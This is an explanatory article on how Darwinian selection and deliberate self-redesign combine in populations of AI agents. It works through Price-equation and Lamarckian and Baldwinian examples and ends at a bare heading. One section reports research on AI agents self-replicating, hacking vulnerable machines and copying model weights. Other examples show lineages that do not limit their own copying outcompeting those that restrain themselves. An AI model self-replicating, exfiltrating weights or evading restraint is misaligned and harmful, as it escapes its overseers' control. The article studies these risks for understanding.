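# Deliberate self-redesign and blind selection in populations of AI agents

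## Basic terms of selection, variation and self-redesign

An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model connected to software tools, that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision. An agent consists of files, so anyone with access to them, sometimes including the agent itself, can copy or edit it. Self-redesign is an agent's deliberate change to its own code, model, instructions or tools, or to those of its successors. Natural selection is change in a population caused by inherited differences that affect how many copies or descendants its members leave. Biologists developed the theory of natural selection for organisms that cannot plan their mutations, and it is an open question how much of it applies to agents that can plan theirs.

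Suppose a thousand copies of one coding agent each run on a rented server, and each can edit the agent that will replace it. Every copy studies its own failures and writes a successor that it expects to do better. Despite their edits, 990 of the copies leave only one successor each. The other ten find a change that makes the successor cheaper to run, and the savings pay for extra copies, so these ten and their descendants average one and a half successors per round. If the advantage passes on intact, the cheaper design makes up about 97 per cent of the population after twenty rounds. Every edit was deliberate, yet no agent planned that result. If the 990 had instead noticed the savings and adopted the cheaper design in the next round, the whole population would have changed at once, leaving no difference between the two designs for selection to act on. Does planned improvement make Darwinian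 selection irrelevant, or does selection still determine which designs, and which ways of redesigning, persist?

### What selection requires

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) set out the requirements for evolution by natural selection. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary. Lewontin found three principles in Darwin's argument. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour (variation). Different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (differential fitness). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations (inheritance). Lewontin writes of these principles, "While they hold, a population will undergo evolutionary change."

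Lewontin pointed out that selection has very general requirements. Inheritance can work through genes, other parts of the cell or culture, as long as fitness correlates between parent and offspring. The reason some variants reproduce more than others does not matter. Resources do not have to be scarce either. If two bacterial strains grow in more broth than they can use, selection still occurs when one divides faster than the other. Fitness here means only the rate at which a design leaves copies or descendants, whatever its designer wanted, and it depends on the environment. Lewontin described test-tube experiments with self-copying RNA in which the original molecule and a mutant both doubled every minute. When the experimenters added an inhibitor, the mutant took 2.0 minutes to double and the original took 4.1.

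The principles also don't specify where variation comes from. Individuals must differ, but the differences can come from copying errors or from carefully reasoned edits. The thousand agents differ, their successors resemble them, and some leave more successors than others, so they meet all three conditions even though no mutation in the story was an accident. Planning could exempt them from selection only by removing one of these conditions, for instance if all the agents settled on one design.

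Some disagreement about whether selection "still applies" to agents that redesign themselves is about what the term means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, philosophers use "natural selection" either for a single cause within Darwin's process or for the whole repeating cycle, including variation and inheritance. Lewontin's conditions describe the cycle. Someone who means the whole cycle may well think that deliberate design changes it beyond recognition, while someone who means only the sorting of types by reproductive success will see the same sorting as before.

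### Blind and directed variation

Variation is blind when the chance that a variant appears does not depend on whether it would help. For example, suppose the environment changes so that a useless trait becomes useful, while everything else about the organisms stays the same. If the trait appears no more often than before, variation in that trait is blind. Blind variants need not be equally likely. Some mutations occur far more often than others, and radiation can raise the rate of many at once, both harmful and helpful.

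The classic evidence that bacterial mutations are blind in this sense comes from resistance to viruses. When a virus attacks a bacterial culture, the cloudy liquid clears as the cells die. Hours or days later, it often turns cloudy again with resistant bacteria, whose descendants are also resistant. Either contact with the virus had made a few cells resistant, or a few had mutated before it arrived. Nobody could check directly, because at that time the only way to identify resistant cells was to expose them to the virus, and a survivor's offspring would be resistant under either explanation.

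Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, found a statistical way round the difficulty. Luria started many separate cultures from between 50 and 500 bacteria each, so few that a resistant one was unlikely to be among them. He let each culture grow to hundreds of millions of cells, spread the bacteria on plates covered with virus and counted the resistant colonies. If the virus induces resistance, every bacterium has the same small chance of becoming resistant on contact, and the counts should follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If resistance comes from mutation during growth, the number of resistant cells depends on when the mutation occurred. A mutation in the last division leaves one resistant cell, while a mutation ten divisions earlier leaves about a thousand. Early mutations are rare because few cells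 exist at that stage, so most cultures should contain few or no resistant cells, and an occasional culture should contain a great many.

The number of resistant bacteria varied as chance predicts across repeated samples from a single culture, with a mean of 16.7 and a variance of 15 in one run of ten. It varied far more across separate cultures, with a mean of 28.6 and a variance of 6,431 in a series of 87. Twenty-nine of these cultures had no resistant bacteria, seventeen had exactly one, and four had more than 200. If each bacterium had an independent chance of becoming resistant on contact, and the mean were 28.6, fewer than one culture in a trillion would have none.

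The empty cultures also give a mutation rate. If mutations occur independently, the share of cultures without any is e^(−m), where m is the average number of mutations per culture. A third of the cultures were empty, so m is about 1.1, and with 240 million bacteria per culture that comes to roughly three mutations per billion cell divisions. A second estimate, from the average count, was about five times higher, since a few jackpots can raise the average a lot. The standard deviation in this series was also higher than the theory predicted, at 2.8 times the mean instead of 1.5. Luria and Delbrück suggested that actively growing cells might mutate more often than crowded ones, which would produce more early mutations. The mutation rate would then depend on the state of the cell, but still not on the presence of the virus.

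They claimed to have proved only that resistance in their own case arises "independently of the action of the virus", and left open whether the rule was general. CRISPR immunity is at least one exception. A bacterium stores a fragment of an attacking virus's DNA and passes it on to its descendants, which the teaching site Explore Biology counts as Lamarckian evolution, the inheritance of something acquired during life.

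Language models can produce blind variation as well. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) built very small models, of about 1.2 million parameters, that write a program which, when run, trains a new model to write the same program. Each model picks characters at random, weighted by learned probabilities, and an unlucky pick becomes a mutation. Over three generations of twenty offspring each, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. The rest were broken, one of them because a mutation had changed the name of the file in which the program must save its model. Hintze then added comments to the program, which a computer skips. A harmless mutation in the comments changed "ever" to "evs.", and all twenty of that mutant's offspring inherited it.

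Variation is directed when something produces a new variant because it expects an improvement. The expectation can be wrong, and variation can be more or less directed. An agent that guesses slightly better than chance directs its variation slightly. Variation is also always directed towards a particular aim. One of the thousand agents may edit its successor to write cleaner code, and succeed, while the edit changes the number of copies only by accident. That edit is directed with respect to the agent's aim but blind with respect to fitness.

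### Origin, inheritance and selection

It is easy to slide from "the agents design their own variants" to "selection no longer acts on them". The inference fails because how variants arise, how they pass on, and who or what sorts them are separate matters, which combine quite freely:

| Process | How variants arise | What passes on | What does the sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria facing a virus | Blind mutation | Genes | The virus, which kills sensitive cells |
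| Dog breeding | Blind mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Genes | The breeder |
| Bus timetables from a genetic algorithm | Random changes made by a program | The timetable | A score for each timetable |
| Program search with a language model | Edits that the model proposes | The program's text | An automatic test |
| The thousand agents | Edits that each agent plans | Whatever files the successor receives | Running costs |

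Hintze uses the timetable example to show that selection can improve something that cannot reproduce, because the algorithm does all the copying. When engineers put a language model into such a loop to propose changes, the model supplies the variation but does not itself reproduce. In Hintze's own experiments, the surrounding software applies the same rules to every model and never inspects a program or decides what an offspring will be.

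That difference is close to the one between artificial and natural selection. Under artificial selection, someone chooses which individuals reproduce in order to favor a trait. A breeder does this, and so does a company that keeps the ten agents with the best test scores and deletes the rest. The company's test is an evaluator, which is any test or judge that determines which candidate redesigns survive. Under natural selection, nobody chooses, and some types leave more descendants because their traits suit their environment. The boundary is not sharp. If thousands of customers independently renew the cheaper agent, each renewal is a choice, but nobody has chosen the resulting population.

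An agent's choice among candidate designs differs from selection in the population. Suppose one of the thousand agents drafts ten successors, tests them and starts the best. Although this resembles artificial selection, the nine rejected drafts were never started and never belonged to the population. At the population level, the drafting and testing are part of how one new variant arose, and sorting begins when that variant competes with the successors of other agents. An agent can therefore choose well by its own standards while its lineage, the design together with all its descendants, dies out. The Price equation, an identity from evolutionary theory, can be used to calculate separately how much agents' own choices and sorting contribute to change in the population.

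### What an agent can copy and change

An agent built on a language model has several parts, and some are easier for it to alter than others. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model responds. The harness is ordinary code that feeds the model its input and carries out the actions it requests. Prompts are standing instructions in plain language. Many agents also have a memory of notes from earlier work, and tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. An agent with the right permissions can rewrite a prompt, a note or a tool in seconds and read what it has written. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines future AIs copying their code and changing any aspect of it "as easily as editing any other computer program".

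Hintze points out that a model cannot ordinarily read its own weights, although an agent with access to the file system can copy the file that holds them. Copying is exact and takes little computing, but Hintze concludes that a model which reproduces only in this way does not evolve, because its copies do not vary. Changing weights usefully generally requires training, which takes much more computing. Hintze also had a small existing model, Qwen3-0.6B, teach a child model from the parent's output. One copy took days of computing and billions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The instructions for reproduction reached the child almost intact, but only part of the parent's knowledge did.

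The conclusion about exact copies applies only to the weights. Two agents with identical weights but different prompts behave differently, and if each passes its prompt to its successor, the difference is heritable. Selection can then act on prompts, notes and tools while the weights stay fixed. Instructions for editing a successor are stored in the same files and are inherited too.

### How far this has gone by late 2026

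Agents can copy themselves in controlled tests, but researchers have not yet reported a self-sustaining population outside them. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) to measure four skills: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing copies on other computers, and persisting there. In 2025 they judged that leading models posed no credible threat of self-replication, though the models passed many of the component tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that several of these skills are improving, but only in simplified environments. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had agents break into deliberately vulnerable machines and start a working copy of a model there, with its harness and prompt. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6 per cent of attempts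 and the later Opus 4.6 in 81 per cent. Opus 4.6 was copying the weights of Qwen, an openly available model, so the new copy belonged to Qwen's lineage. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and knew of nobody who had done this with such models in the wild. In October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported experiments at the AI company Anthropic with cheap household devices, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. Models of up to 30 billion parameters completed many of the steps but had trouble combining them, while GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed a simplified version from start to finish. That version left out some security steps, as The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to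 data centres* (2026) notes. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of the year if they improve at their historical rate, and such a replicator might then double in number only every few days. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, sees "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", and Jessica Ji of Georgetown University says that nobody yet knows how likely such spread is.

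AI systems also do a growing share of AI research. In Hintze's study a commercial model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and ran every experiment, while Hintze prompted it, reviewed the code and checked the results. It is less clear whether such work leads to accelerating improvement. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey not yet peer-reviewed, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) find systems that retain useful changes to themselves and, in limited settings, get better at producing further changes. They find no study that establishes reliably accelerating improvement, and they identify the quality of feedback as one of the main constraints. An agent that cannot tell which of its changes helped may do little better than blind variation, even if it plans every edit.

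## Adding up selection and redesign with the Price equation

A population of agents changes when agents edit their successors and when some agents leave more successors than others. The Price equation splits the change in a trait's average over one round of reproduction into a part due to each cause. According to *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020), George Price first used the equation for genes in 1970 and soon extended it to every kind of evolutionary change.

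### Deriving the equation

Take a population with several types of agent and a trait with a numerical value, such as running cost. For each type i, write:

- qᵢ for its share of the population before reproduction
- wᵢ for its relative fitness, which is its number of successors per agent divided by the population's average
- zᵢ for its trait value
- zᵢ′ for the average trait value among its successors.

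The successors of type i make up a share qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ of the next round. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, stresses that this share is defined by descent. If a type i agent builds a successor unlike itself, that successor still counts towards qᵢ′, and the difference appears in zᵢ′. The equation can therefore handle redesign as easily as copying.

The trait's average is Σqᵢzᵢ before reproduction and Σqᵢ′zᵢ′ afterwards, where Σ means the sum over all types. Now add and subtract Σqᵢ′zᵢ, the average that the next round would have if every successor resembled its parent:

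change in average = (Σqᵢ′zᵢ − Σqᵢzᵢ) + (Σqᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σqᵢ′zᵢ)

Only the shares differ inside the left-hand bracket. Since qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ and relative fitness averages one, the bracket equals the covariance of relative fitness with the trait, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to leave more successors. Only the trait values differ inside the right-hand bracket. It is the average change from parent to offspring, in which parents with more successors count for more. With Δzᵢ = zᵢ′ − zᵢ, and E for the average over the population, this gives

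change in average = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Gardner calls Cov(w, z) the selection term and E(wΔz) the transmission term.

The transmission term contains everything except selection. For a population of agents, that includes copying errors, failed training runs, an operator's edits and deliberate redesign, so a large transmission term doesn't prove that any planning took place. In genetics the term is usually close to zero, because cells copy DNA faithfully and mutations are blind, so biologists can often ignore it. Nettle (2020) argues in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* that researchers can't safely ignore it for human culture, because people have learning biases, faulty memories and deliberate strategies. The same argument applies at least as strongly to agents that plan their successors.

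Selection and redesign can change a population in the same direction. In the earlier example of a thousand coding agents, ten had a cheaper design and each left 50% more successors than the others did. If agents with the cheaper design have the value 1 and the rest have the value 0, the average starts at 0.01. If the other 990 all switch their successors to the cheaper design in one round, selection adds about 0.005 to the average and redesign, which the Price equation counts as transmission, adds about 0.985.

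According to Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, selection often improves a trait while transmission degrades it, and the two may reach a balance.

### Agents that limit their own copying

Suppose the trait is the share of its resources that an agent spends on copying itself. Half the agents spend 0.1 and leave 1.0 successors on average, and half spend 0.5 and leave 1.5. The average agent leaves 1.25 successors.

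| | Low-copying agents | High-copying agents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of population before | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of resources spent on copying | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Successors per agent | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Relative fitness | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Share of next round by descent | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The trait's average starts at 0.300. If every successor had the same trait value as its parent, the next average would be 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.340, so selection adds 0.04.

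Now suppose every agent decides to restrain its lineage by cutting its successor's copying share by a fifth. Low-copying agents reduce it by 0.02 and high-copying agents by 0.10. Weighted by descent, these cuts lower the average by 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.068, to 0.272, although the agents that copy most still leave the most successors. A cut of about 12 per cent by every agent would have offset selection in this round.

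If only the low-copying agents make this reduction, redesign subtracts 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 from the average. Selection still adds 0.04, so the average rises to 0.332.

To go beyond a single round, one has to assume something about later fitness. Suppose that the number of successors rises in a straight line with the copying share, through the two points in the example, and that the same agents repeat the same cut in every round:

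| Round | Average copying share if all cut | High-copying lineage's share if all cut | Average copying share if only low-copying agents cut | High-copying lineage's share if only low-copying agents cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.272 | 0.60 | 0.332 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.238 | 0.68 | 0.368 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.049 | 0.89 | 0.496 | 0.99 |

If everyone cuts, the high-copying lineage still grows to 89 per cent of the population, but by then its members spend only about 5 per cent of their resources on copying. Selection largely determines which lineage dominates, while its members' traits are the result of redesign. If only the low-copying agents cut, they soon almost disappear, so redesign has almost no effect on the average. In the tenth round, it lowers the average by about 0.00002.

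A more drastic cut by the low-copying agents would barely help. If they reduced their successors' copying share to zero at once, redesign would subtract 0.04 and cancel selection for that round. They would then have nothing left to cut, and the average would rise to 0.36 in the next round. Restraint that starts in the more successful lineage doesn't help for long either. If only the high-copying agents cut their successors' copying share by a fifth each round, by the eighth round their share is lower than that of the agents that never cut. From then on, the agents that never cut leave more successors and eventually take over.

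Redesign offsets selection only while all the agents are disposed to redesign. Once some lineages reduce the trait and others do not, and reducing it leaves a lineage with fewer successors, selection favors the lineages that do not reduce it. The size of the reduction matters less than whether every lineage keeps making it.

A falling average is also weak evidence of what selection favors. Nettle simulated a thousand singers over twenty generations, each learning from five singers in the generation before. In one version, singers with unpredictable songs had more prestige and attracted more learners, so selection favored unpredictable songs. But learners forgot the surprising passages and replaced them with more obvious ones. Songs became steadily more predictable, and the graph looked almost identical to that of another version in which selection favored predictable songs and learners added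 no bias. Someone who saw only the falling average in the first case above might likewise conclude that selection favored restraint, when in every round it favored more copying.

### Fisher's theorem

If the trait is fitness itself, the equation leads to a result named after the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher. Write f for an agent's expected number of successors, before dividing by the average. The selection term then equals the variance of f divided by the average of f. If every successor has the same fitness as its parent, the transmission term is zero, which leaves

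change in average fitness = Var(f) / average f

Without mutation, average fitness never falls, because a variance cannot be negative. Harris (2026) derives this version of the theorem in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. In the example above without any cuts, the variance is 0.0625 and the average is 1.25, so average fitness rises by 0.05 to 1.30. The gains shrink as the low-copying agents disappear, and average fitness levels off at 1.5, the highest fitness present at the start.

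Fisher's own claim was narrower. Frank (2026) points out in *Causal attribution by the chain rule* that Fisher insisted in 1941 that he had never written about the evolution of average fitness. His theorem concerns only the part of the change in average fitness that comes from shifts in how common each gene is, with each gene's average effect on fitness held constant. That part always equals the genetic variance in fitness. The rest comes from anything that changes the genes' effects, such as a new environment or new combinations of genes, and may be negative.

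The simple version, in which average fitness cannot fall, assumes that successors are as fit as their parents. Agents that redesign their successors may violate this assumption by a wide margin. Suppose the agents in the example leave the copying share unchanged but rewrite their successors to produce cleaner code, and the rewrite lowers every successor's fitness by a tenth. Selection still adds 0.05, but redesign subtracts 0.13, so average fitness falls from 1.25 to 1.17. Any loss above about 4 per cent would outweigh selection. A rewrite that raised fitness by a tenth would add 0.13, well over twice what selection adds. Selection among existing types cannot raise average fitness above that of the best current type, but redesign can produce successors much fitter or much less fit than any current agent.

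Genetic mutations are usually small, and most of those that affect fitness reduce it, so in biology selection pushes average fitness up and mutation pushes it down until they balance. Harris expects advanced AIs to design descendants that may have little in common with their parents. In Harris's model of such systems, fitness can fall towards zero unless further assumptions hold.

Exact copying does not guarantee the condition either. If the price of computing rises, a perfect copy may leave fewer successors than its parent did.

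### Limits of the equation

The Price equation is an identity that follows from the definitions of shares, fitness and averages, so it is true of any population to which those definitions apply. The equation alone does not determine which term will be larger. That depends on how much fitness varies with the trait and how much agents change their successors. One round's result also does not determine the next, so the figures for later rounds above required an added assumption about fitness, and a different assumption would have produced different figures.

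Some critics conclude that the equation is useless. Frank quotes van Veelen and colleagues, who compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. He also quotes the biologist Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, who think it can fool people into believing they have built a model. Frank himself called the equation a mathematical tautology in 1995, but he thinks it is valuable because it makes hidden relations visible. Gardner replies that a child learning football does need to hear that the team with more goals wins. Similarly, the equation defines selection without describing how any particular population works. It cannot forecast whether planning agents will outpace selection, but it shows what anyone making that forecast must estimate.

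Applying the equation also requires knowing who descended from whom. This is easy for an agent that copies its code from one parent, but harder for one that takes its prompt from one source, its tools from three others and its weights from a company's latest release. Frank's version allows a descendant to be divided among several ancestors, and *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (Borgstede, 2025) extends the equation to cases where being a parent or an offspring is a matter of degree. Frank also describes an extension by Kerr and Godfrey-Smith for newcomers with no ancestors in the population. If a developer adds freshly trained agents, the equation gains a third term, equal to the newcomers' share multiplied by the difference between their average and the old population's.

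The amounts assigned to selection and redesign also depend on how one divides the change. Frank gives an equally exact alternative, Cov(w, z′) + E(Δz), which measures selection on the successors' trait values and weights every parent's edit equally. Where every agent cuts by a fifth, this form assigns 0.032 to selection and −0.060 to redesign, instead of 0.040 and −0.068. The total is −0.028 either way. The average would have risen by 0.040 with no redesign and fallen by 0.060 if all agents had left equally many successors, and these changes add up to −0.020. The remaining −0.008 requires both selection and redesign, because it arises when the agents that make the largest cuts also leave the most successors. The usual form counts it under transmission, and the alternative counts it under selection. The philosopher Samir Okasha prefers the alternative because it keeps fitness out of the transmission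 term, while Frank would choose whichever suits the problem.

Philosophers also dispute whether the terms describe causes. Suppose the high-copying agents happen to run on cheaper servers, and the servers, not the copying budget, account for their extra successors. The covariance is still 0.04, although the copying share has had no effect on fitness. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, argue that the terms have a causal meaning only if one adds substantive assumptions about what causes what. Frank takes a similar view in his 2026 article, that the split is pure algebra and causes come in only when someone chooses a comparison and states what stays constant in it. Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, objects that Okasha and Otsuka set aside hidden common causes, such as the cheap servers, for simplicity, and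 that their account of what would have happened otherwise lacks good support. The disagreement is part of a longer one about whether evolutionary theory as a whole describes causes or only statistical patterns in populations, which Otsuka surveys in *A critical review of the statisticalist debate*. For agents, an operator could settle at least part of the question by assigning copying budgets at random across cheap and expensive servers and counting the successors.

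## Inheriting acquired improvements

In the Price equation, any difference between parents and their successors counts as transmission, whatever caused it. One possible cause is experience. If an agent learns something during a week of work and its successor starts with that knowledge, the population improves even when every agent leaves the same number of successors. Passing on improvements acquired during an individual's life is called Lamarckian inheritance, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. In 1809 he proposed that animals strengthen the organs they use, weaken those they neglect, and pass both kinds of change to their offspring. Darwin accepted a version of this idea. The usual example is a giraffe that stretches its neck to reach high leaves and then has longer-necked calves.

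Directed variation concerns why a variant arises, and Lamarckian inheritance concerns what a successor receives. The two are easy to confuse, partly because many of Lamarck's followers thought that animals acquire new traits by willing them. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *Dismantling Lamarckism*, trace that reading of Lamarck to a hostile critic, Georges Cuvier, and note that Lamarck emphasised neither will nor choice. An agent might reason that a shorter prompt would work better and give one to its successor without trying it. That change is directed, but the inheritance is not Lamarckian because the agent acquired nothing by experience. Another agent might try shortcuts at random, find one that works, and record it for its successor. This is Lamarckian inheritance even though the variation was blind.

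### Body, germ line and files

Animals keep the cells that will become eggs and sperm, the germ line, separate from the rest of the body's cells. A weightlifter's training changes her muscles, but biologists know of no general mechanism that would write the change into the DNA of her eggs. August Weismann argued for this separation in the late nineteenth century, and most biologists have since ruled out Lamarckian inheritance in animals, though a minority suspect limited exceptions. Bacteria have no separate germ line, so the CRISPR immunity described earlier can pass directly to a cell's descendants.

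Even if information about a learned trait could travel from the body to the germ line, it would have to be translated into changes to genes. Genes are instructions for growing a body, and a trait may depend on many of them. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, point out that passing on a learned trait would mean working backwards through development and learning to find which genes would have produced it. Development and learning are complicated and partly random, so this is very hard to compute even when the desired trait is known exactly.

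Neither obstacle applies to an agent's prompts, notes and tools. The agent works from the same files that its successor receives, so the successor inherits any rewritten note unchanged, without translation.

An agent that learns something during a task usually holds it only in its context, the text the model is currently processing, and loses it when the session ends unless something writes it to a file. Moving it from a file into the weights takes training, which can lose much of it, as happened with Hintze's child model.

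### The Baldwin effect

Learning can steer evolution even when parents pass on nothing they learned, as the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896. Individuals that can learn a useful behaviour survive more often, so selection favours genes that make it easier to learn. Over many generations, most of the behaviour may become innate.

Hinton and Nowlan measured how large the effect could be in an extreme case. They imagined an organism whose brain has 20 possible connections and that gains an advantage only if all 20 are set correctly. There are 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million. Without learning, evolution has to find the right one by chance, and a parent that has it will probably not pass it on, because its offspring mix the genes of two parents. Hinton and Nowlan then gave each of the 20 genes three forms. One fixes the connection as present, another fixes it as absent,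 and the third leaves a switch that the organism sets during its life. Each organism tries random combinations of its switches and stops if it finds the correct network.

If each organism has time for 1,000 trials, one with ten correct genes and ten switches has 1,024 combinations to try and about a 62 per cent chance of success. With twelve correct genes and eight switches, the chance is about 98 per cent. A single gene fixed the wrong way makes success impossible. Each correct gene therefore improves an organism's chance of success before the full set is present, so selection can accumulate correct genes one at a time. In a commentary on the paper, Houghton describes learning as giving value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

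In the simulation, the learning population found the good network after producing far fewer than a million organisms, while the population without learning never found it. Some switches remained because, once only a few are left, almost every organism can learn the correct settings quickly, so selection does little to replace them with fixed genes.

The Baldwin effect matters only if evolution without learning has no gradual path to the solution, and Hinton and Nowlan leave open how often that is true of real organisms. The organisms in their model must also be able to recognise the good network when they find it. Learning has drawbacks, and Turney, in *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect*, criticises several researchers for considering only its benefits.

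Software agents could also evolve this way. Suppose an operator deletes an agent's notes after every task and copies only its starting files. Agents then can't pass on what they learn, but those whose starting files help them learn quickly may still leave more copies.

### Speed and premature agreement

Passing on learned improvements directly is faster on many problems than relying on the Baldwin effect, but it can lead the whole population to settle early on a mediocre solution.

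Whitley, Gordon and Mathias (1994), in *Lamarckian evolution, the Baldwin effect and function optimization*, compared the two kinds of inheritance on four-bit strings with a moderately deceptive scoring rule, meaning that small improvements can lead away from the best string. According to Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr (2026), in *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect*, this and another comparison found that Lamarckian populations are quicker on easy problems but more likely to get stuck. Baldwinian populations, which learn but pass on the bits they were born with, are often slower but more reliable on hard problems.

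An invented scoring rule shows how inheriting learned improvements can make the best solution harder to reach. The string 1111 scores five points, and every other four-bit string scores one point per zero, so 0000 scores four. Each individual learns by repeatedly flipping whichever bit raises its score most. From 1110 this leads to 1111, but from 1100 it leads to 0000. Under Lamarckian inheritance, an individual born as 1100 passes on 0000. Its descendants then need three mutations at once to reach a string from which learning leads to 1111, because learning undoes any smaller change. Under Baldwinian inheritance, the same individual scores four points after learning but passes on 1100. Since it scores as well as an individual born as 0000, selection does not remove it, and one more mutation can produce 1110.

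Benito and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a family of deceptive problems made of blocks of bits, using a simple algorithm that keeps one individual at a time. The expected search time rises steeply with block length for evolution without learning and for Lamarckian evolution, but does not depend on block length for Baldwinian evolution. They also ran all three methods on two network puzzles. The first puzzle is to find the largest set of points in which no two share a direct link. On large networks with randomly placed links, evolution without learning found sets of 30.7 points on average, Lamarckian evolution 37.8 and Baldwinian evolution 42.1. The second puzzle is to split the points into two groups with as many links as possible between them. On the same networks, the two learning methods each reached about 23,860 links between the groups, against 23,550 without learning.

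These comparisons largely ignore the resources an agent uses to learn, which Thomsen and Rasmussen (2023) included in *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution*. They simulated populations of 1,000 agents, each with ten bits. The more of these bits match a target string, which represents the environment, the faster the agent gathers resources. Once it has ten units it copies itself, and the copy replaces a random member of the population. Darwinian agents never learn, and their bits change only through copying errors, at a rate of 1 per cent. Lamarckian and Baldwinian agents flip random bits during their lives, undo any flip that slows their gathering, and use up 0.1 units on each attempt. Lamarckian agents pass on their current bits without errors, while Baldwinian agents pass on the bits they were born with, subject to the same errors as Darwinian agents.

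In a constant environment the Lamarckian population improved fastest, and after about 500 time steps every member matched the target. The Baldwinian agents did well during their lives, but their inherited bits improved more slowly than those of the Darwinian agents, because learning used up resources that could have gone into copying. When Thomsen and Rasmussen made learning use a lot of resources, the Darwinian population did best.

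Lamarckian agents also inherited their curiosity, the probability of trying a flip. Selection favored curious agents at first, when most flips helped, but favored incurious ones later, when most flips did harm. Curiosity eventually fell to zero across the population. Because the agents also copied themselves without errors, the population had no source of variation left and could not have adapted if the target had then changed.

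When the target changed quickly, Lamarckian agents did best, followed by Baldwinian and then Darwinian agents. When it changed slowly, the order reversed, because learning burdened agents that seldom needed it.

### Does a saved skill count as inheritance?

Many social scientists call the evolution of firms and cultures Lamarckian because people teach others what they have learned. Hodgson and Knudsen think the label is misleading. Transmission alone is not enough, since viruses also pass between people and biologists don't call epidemics Lamarckian. To separate inheritance from infection, they distinguish between the genotype, the instructions that pass from parent to offspring, and the phenotype, the body and behaviour that develop from those instructions. Inheritance is then Lamarckian only if a trait that develops during life changes the individual's own instructions and the changed instructions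 pass to its offspring.

Human habits do not fit this pattern well. Suppose a cook starts holding her knife differently, and with practice the new grip becomes a habit. An apprentice who watches her copies the grip. He would have learned the same thing if she had held the knife that way only once, so the change in her habits had no part in what he learned. Hodgson and Knudsen conclude that even where the Lamarckian step occurs in social life, it plays no role in how habits spread. Copying a written procedure from one firm to another does not fit the pattern either, because the second firm receives the instructions but nothing that the first firm's staff developed by following them.

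Suppose an agent reads a file of skills before each task. While repairing a program, it discovers that one of its tools crashes on large inputs, so it starts splitting them and adds this trick to the file. Its operator later copies the agent and its file, and the copy splits large inputs from the start. If the file is part of the genotype and the agent's behavior is the phenotype, both steps have taken place. Writing the trick into the file is essential here, though the corresponding step made no difference in the cook's case, because without the new entry the copy would have had to rediscover the trick. By this test, the agent is a better example of Lamarckian inheritance than the cook.

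Small changes to the example can reverse that conclusion. If the agent adds a trick that it has reasoned about but never used, the edit is directed but does not come from acquired behaviour. If a thousand running agents read one shared file, a new entry reaches them all at once without any reproduction, which is closer to what Hodgson and Knudsen compare to infection. An agent that downloads another's file is copying a written procedure. A useful skill that can pass only from an agent to its copies becomes common only if that agent's lineage grows, whereas a freely shared skill can reach every agent while the lineages stay the same size.

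Hodgson and Knudsen doubt that nature could support much Lamarckian inheritance, but one of their reasons is weaker for AI agents. They write that translating an acquired trait back into genes would require the environment to act like an expert redesigning software, who knows which instructions to change and which to keep. An agent that edits its own plain-language notes may be able to do roughly that. Their other concern also applies to agents. An animal that passed on everything it acquired would pass on its injuries and failing eyesight, so something has to limit what offspring inherit, and they think only natural selection can explain those limits in organisms. Similarly, an agent that misdiagnoses a failure will write down the wrong lesson, and its copies will inherit it as faithfully as a correct one. Agents therefore need a filter too, although theirs could be an evaluator that somebody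 designed.

Hodgson's commentary *Social Evolution is Lamarckian* corrects two writers who thought he and Knudsen had ruled out Lamarckian inheritance in society. *Agreeing on generalised Darwinism* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2011) calls the term "Lamarckian" misleading rather than strictly wrong. They are firmer about selection. *Why we need a generalized Darwinism* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) argues that neither human intention nor the inheritance of acquired traits rules out a Darwinian explanation, and that such an explanation is always needed as well.

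### Lo and Zhao's model of adaptation speed

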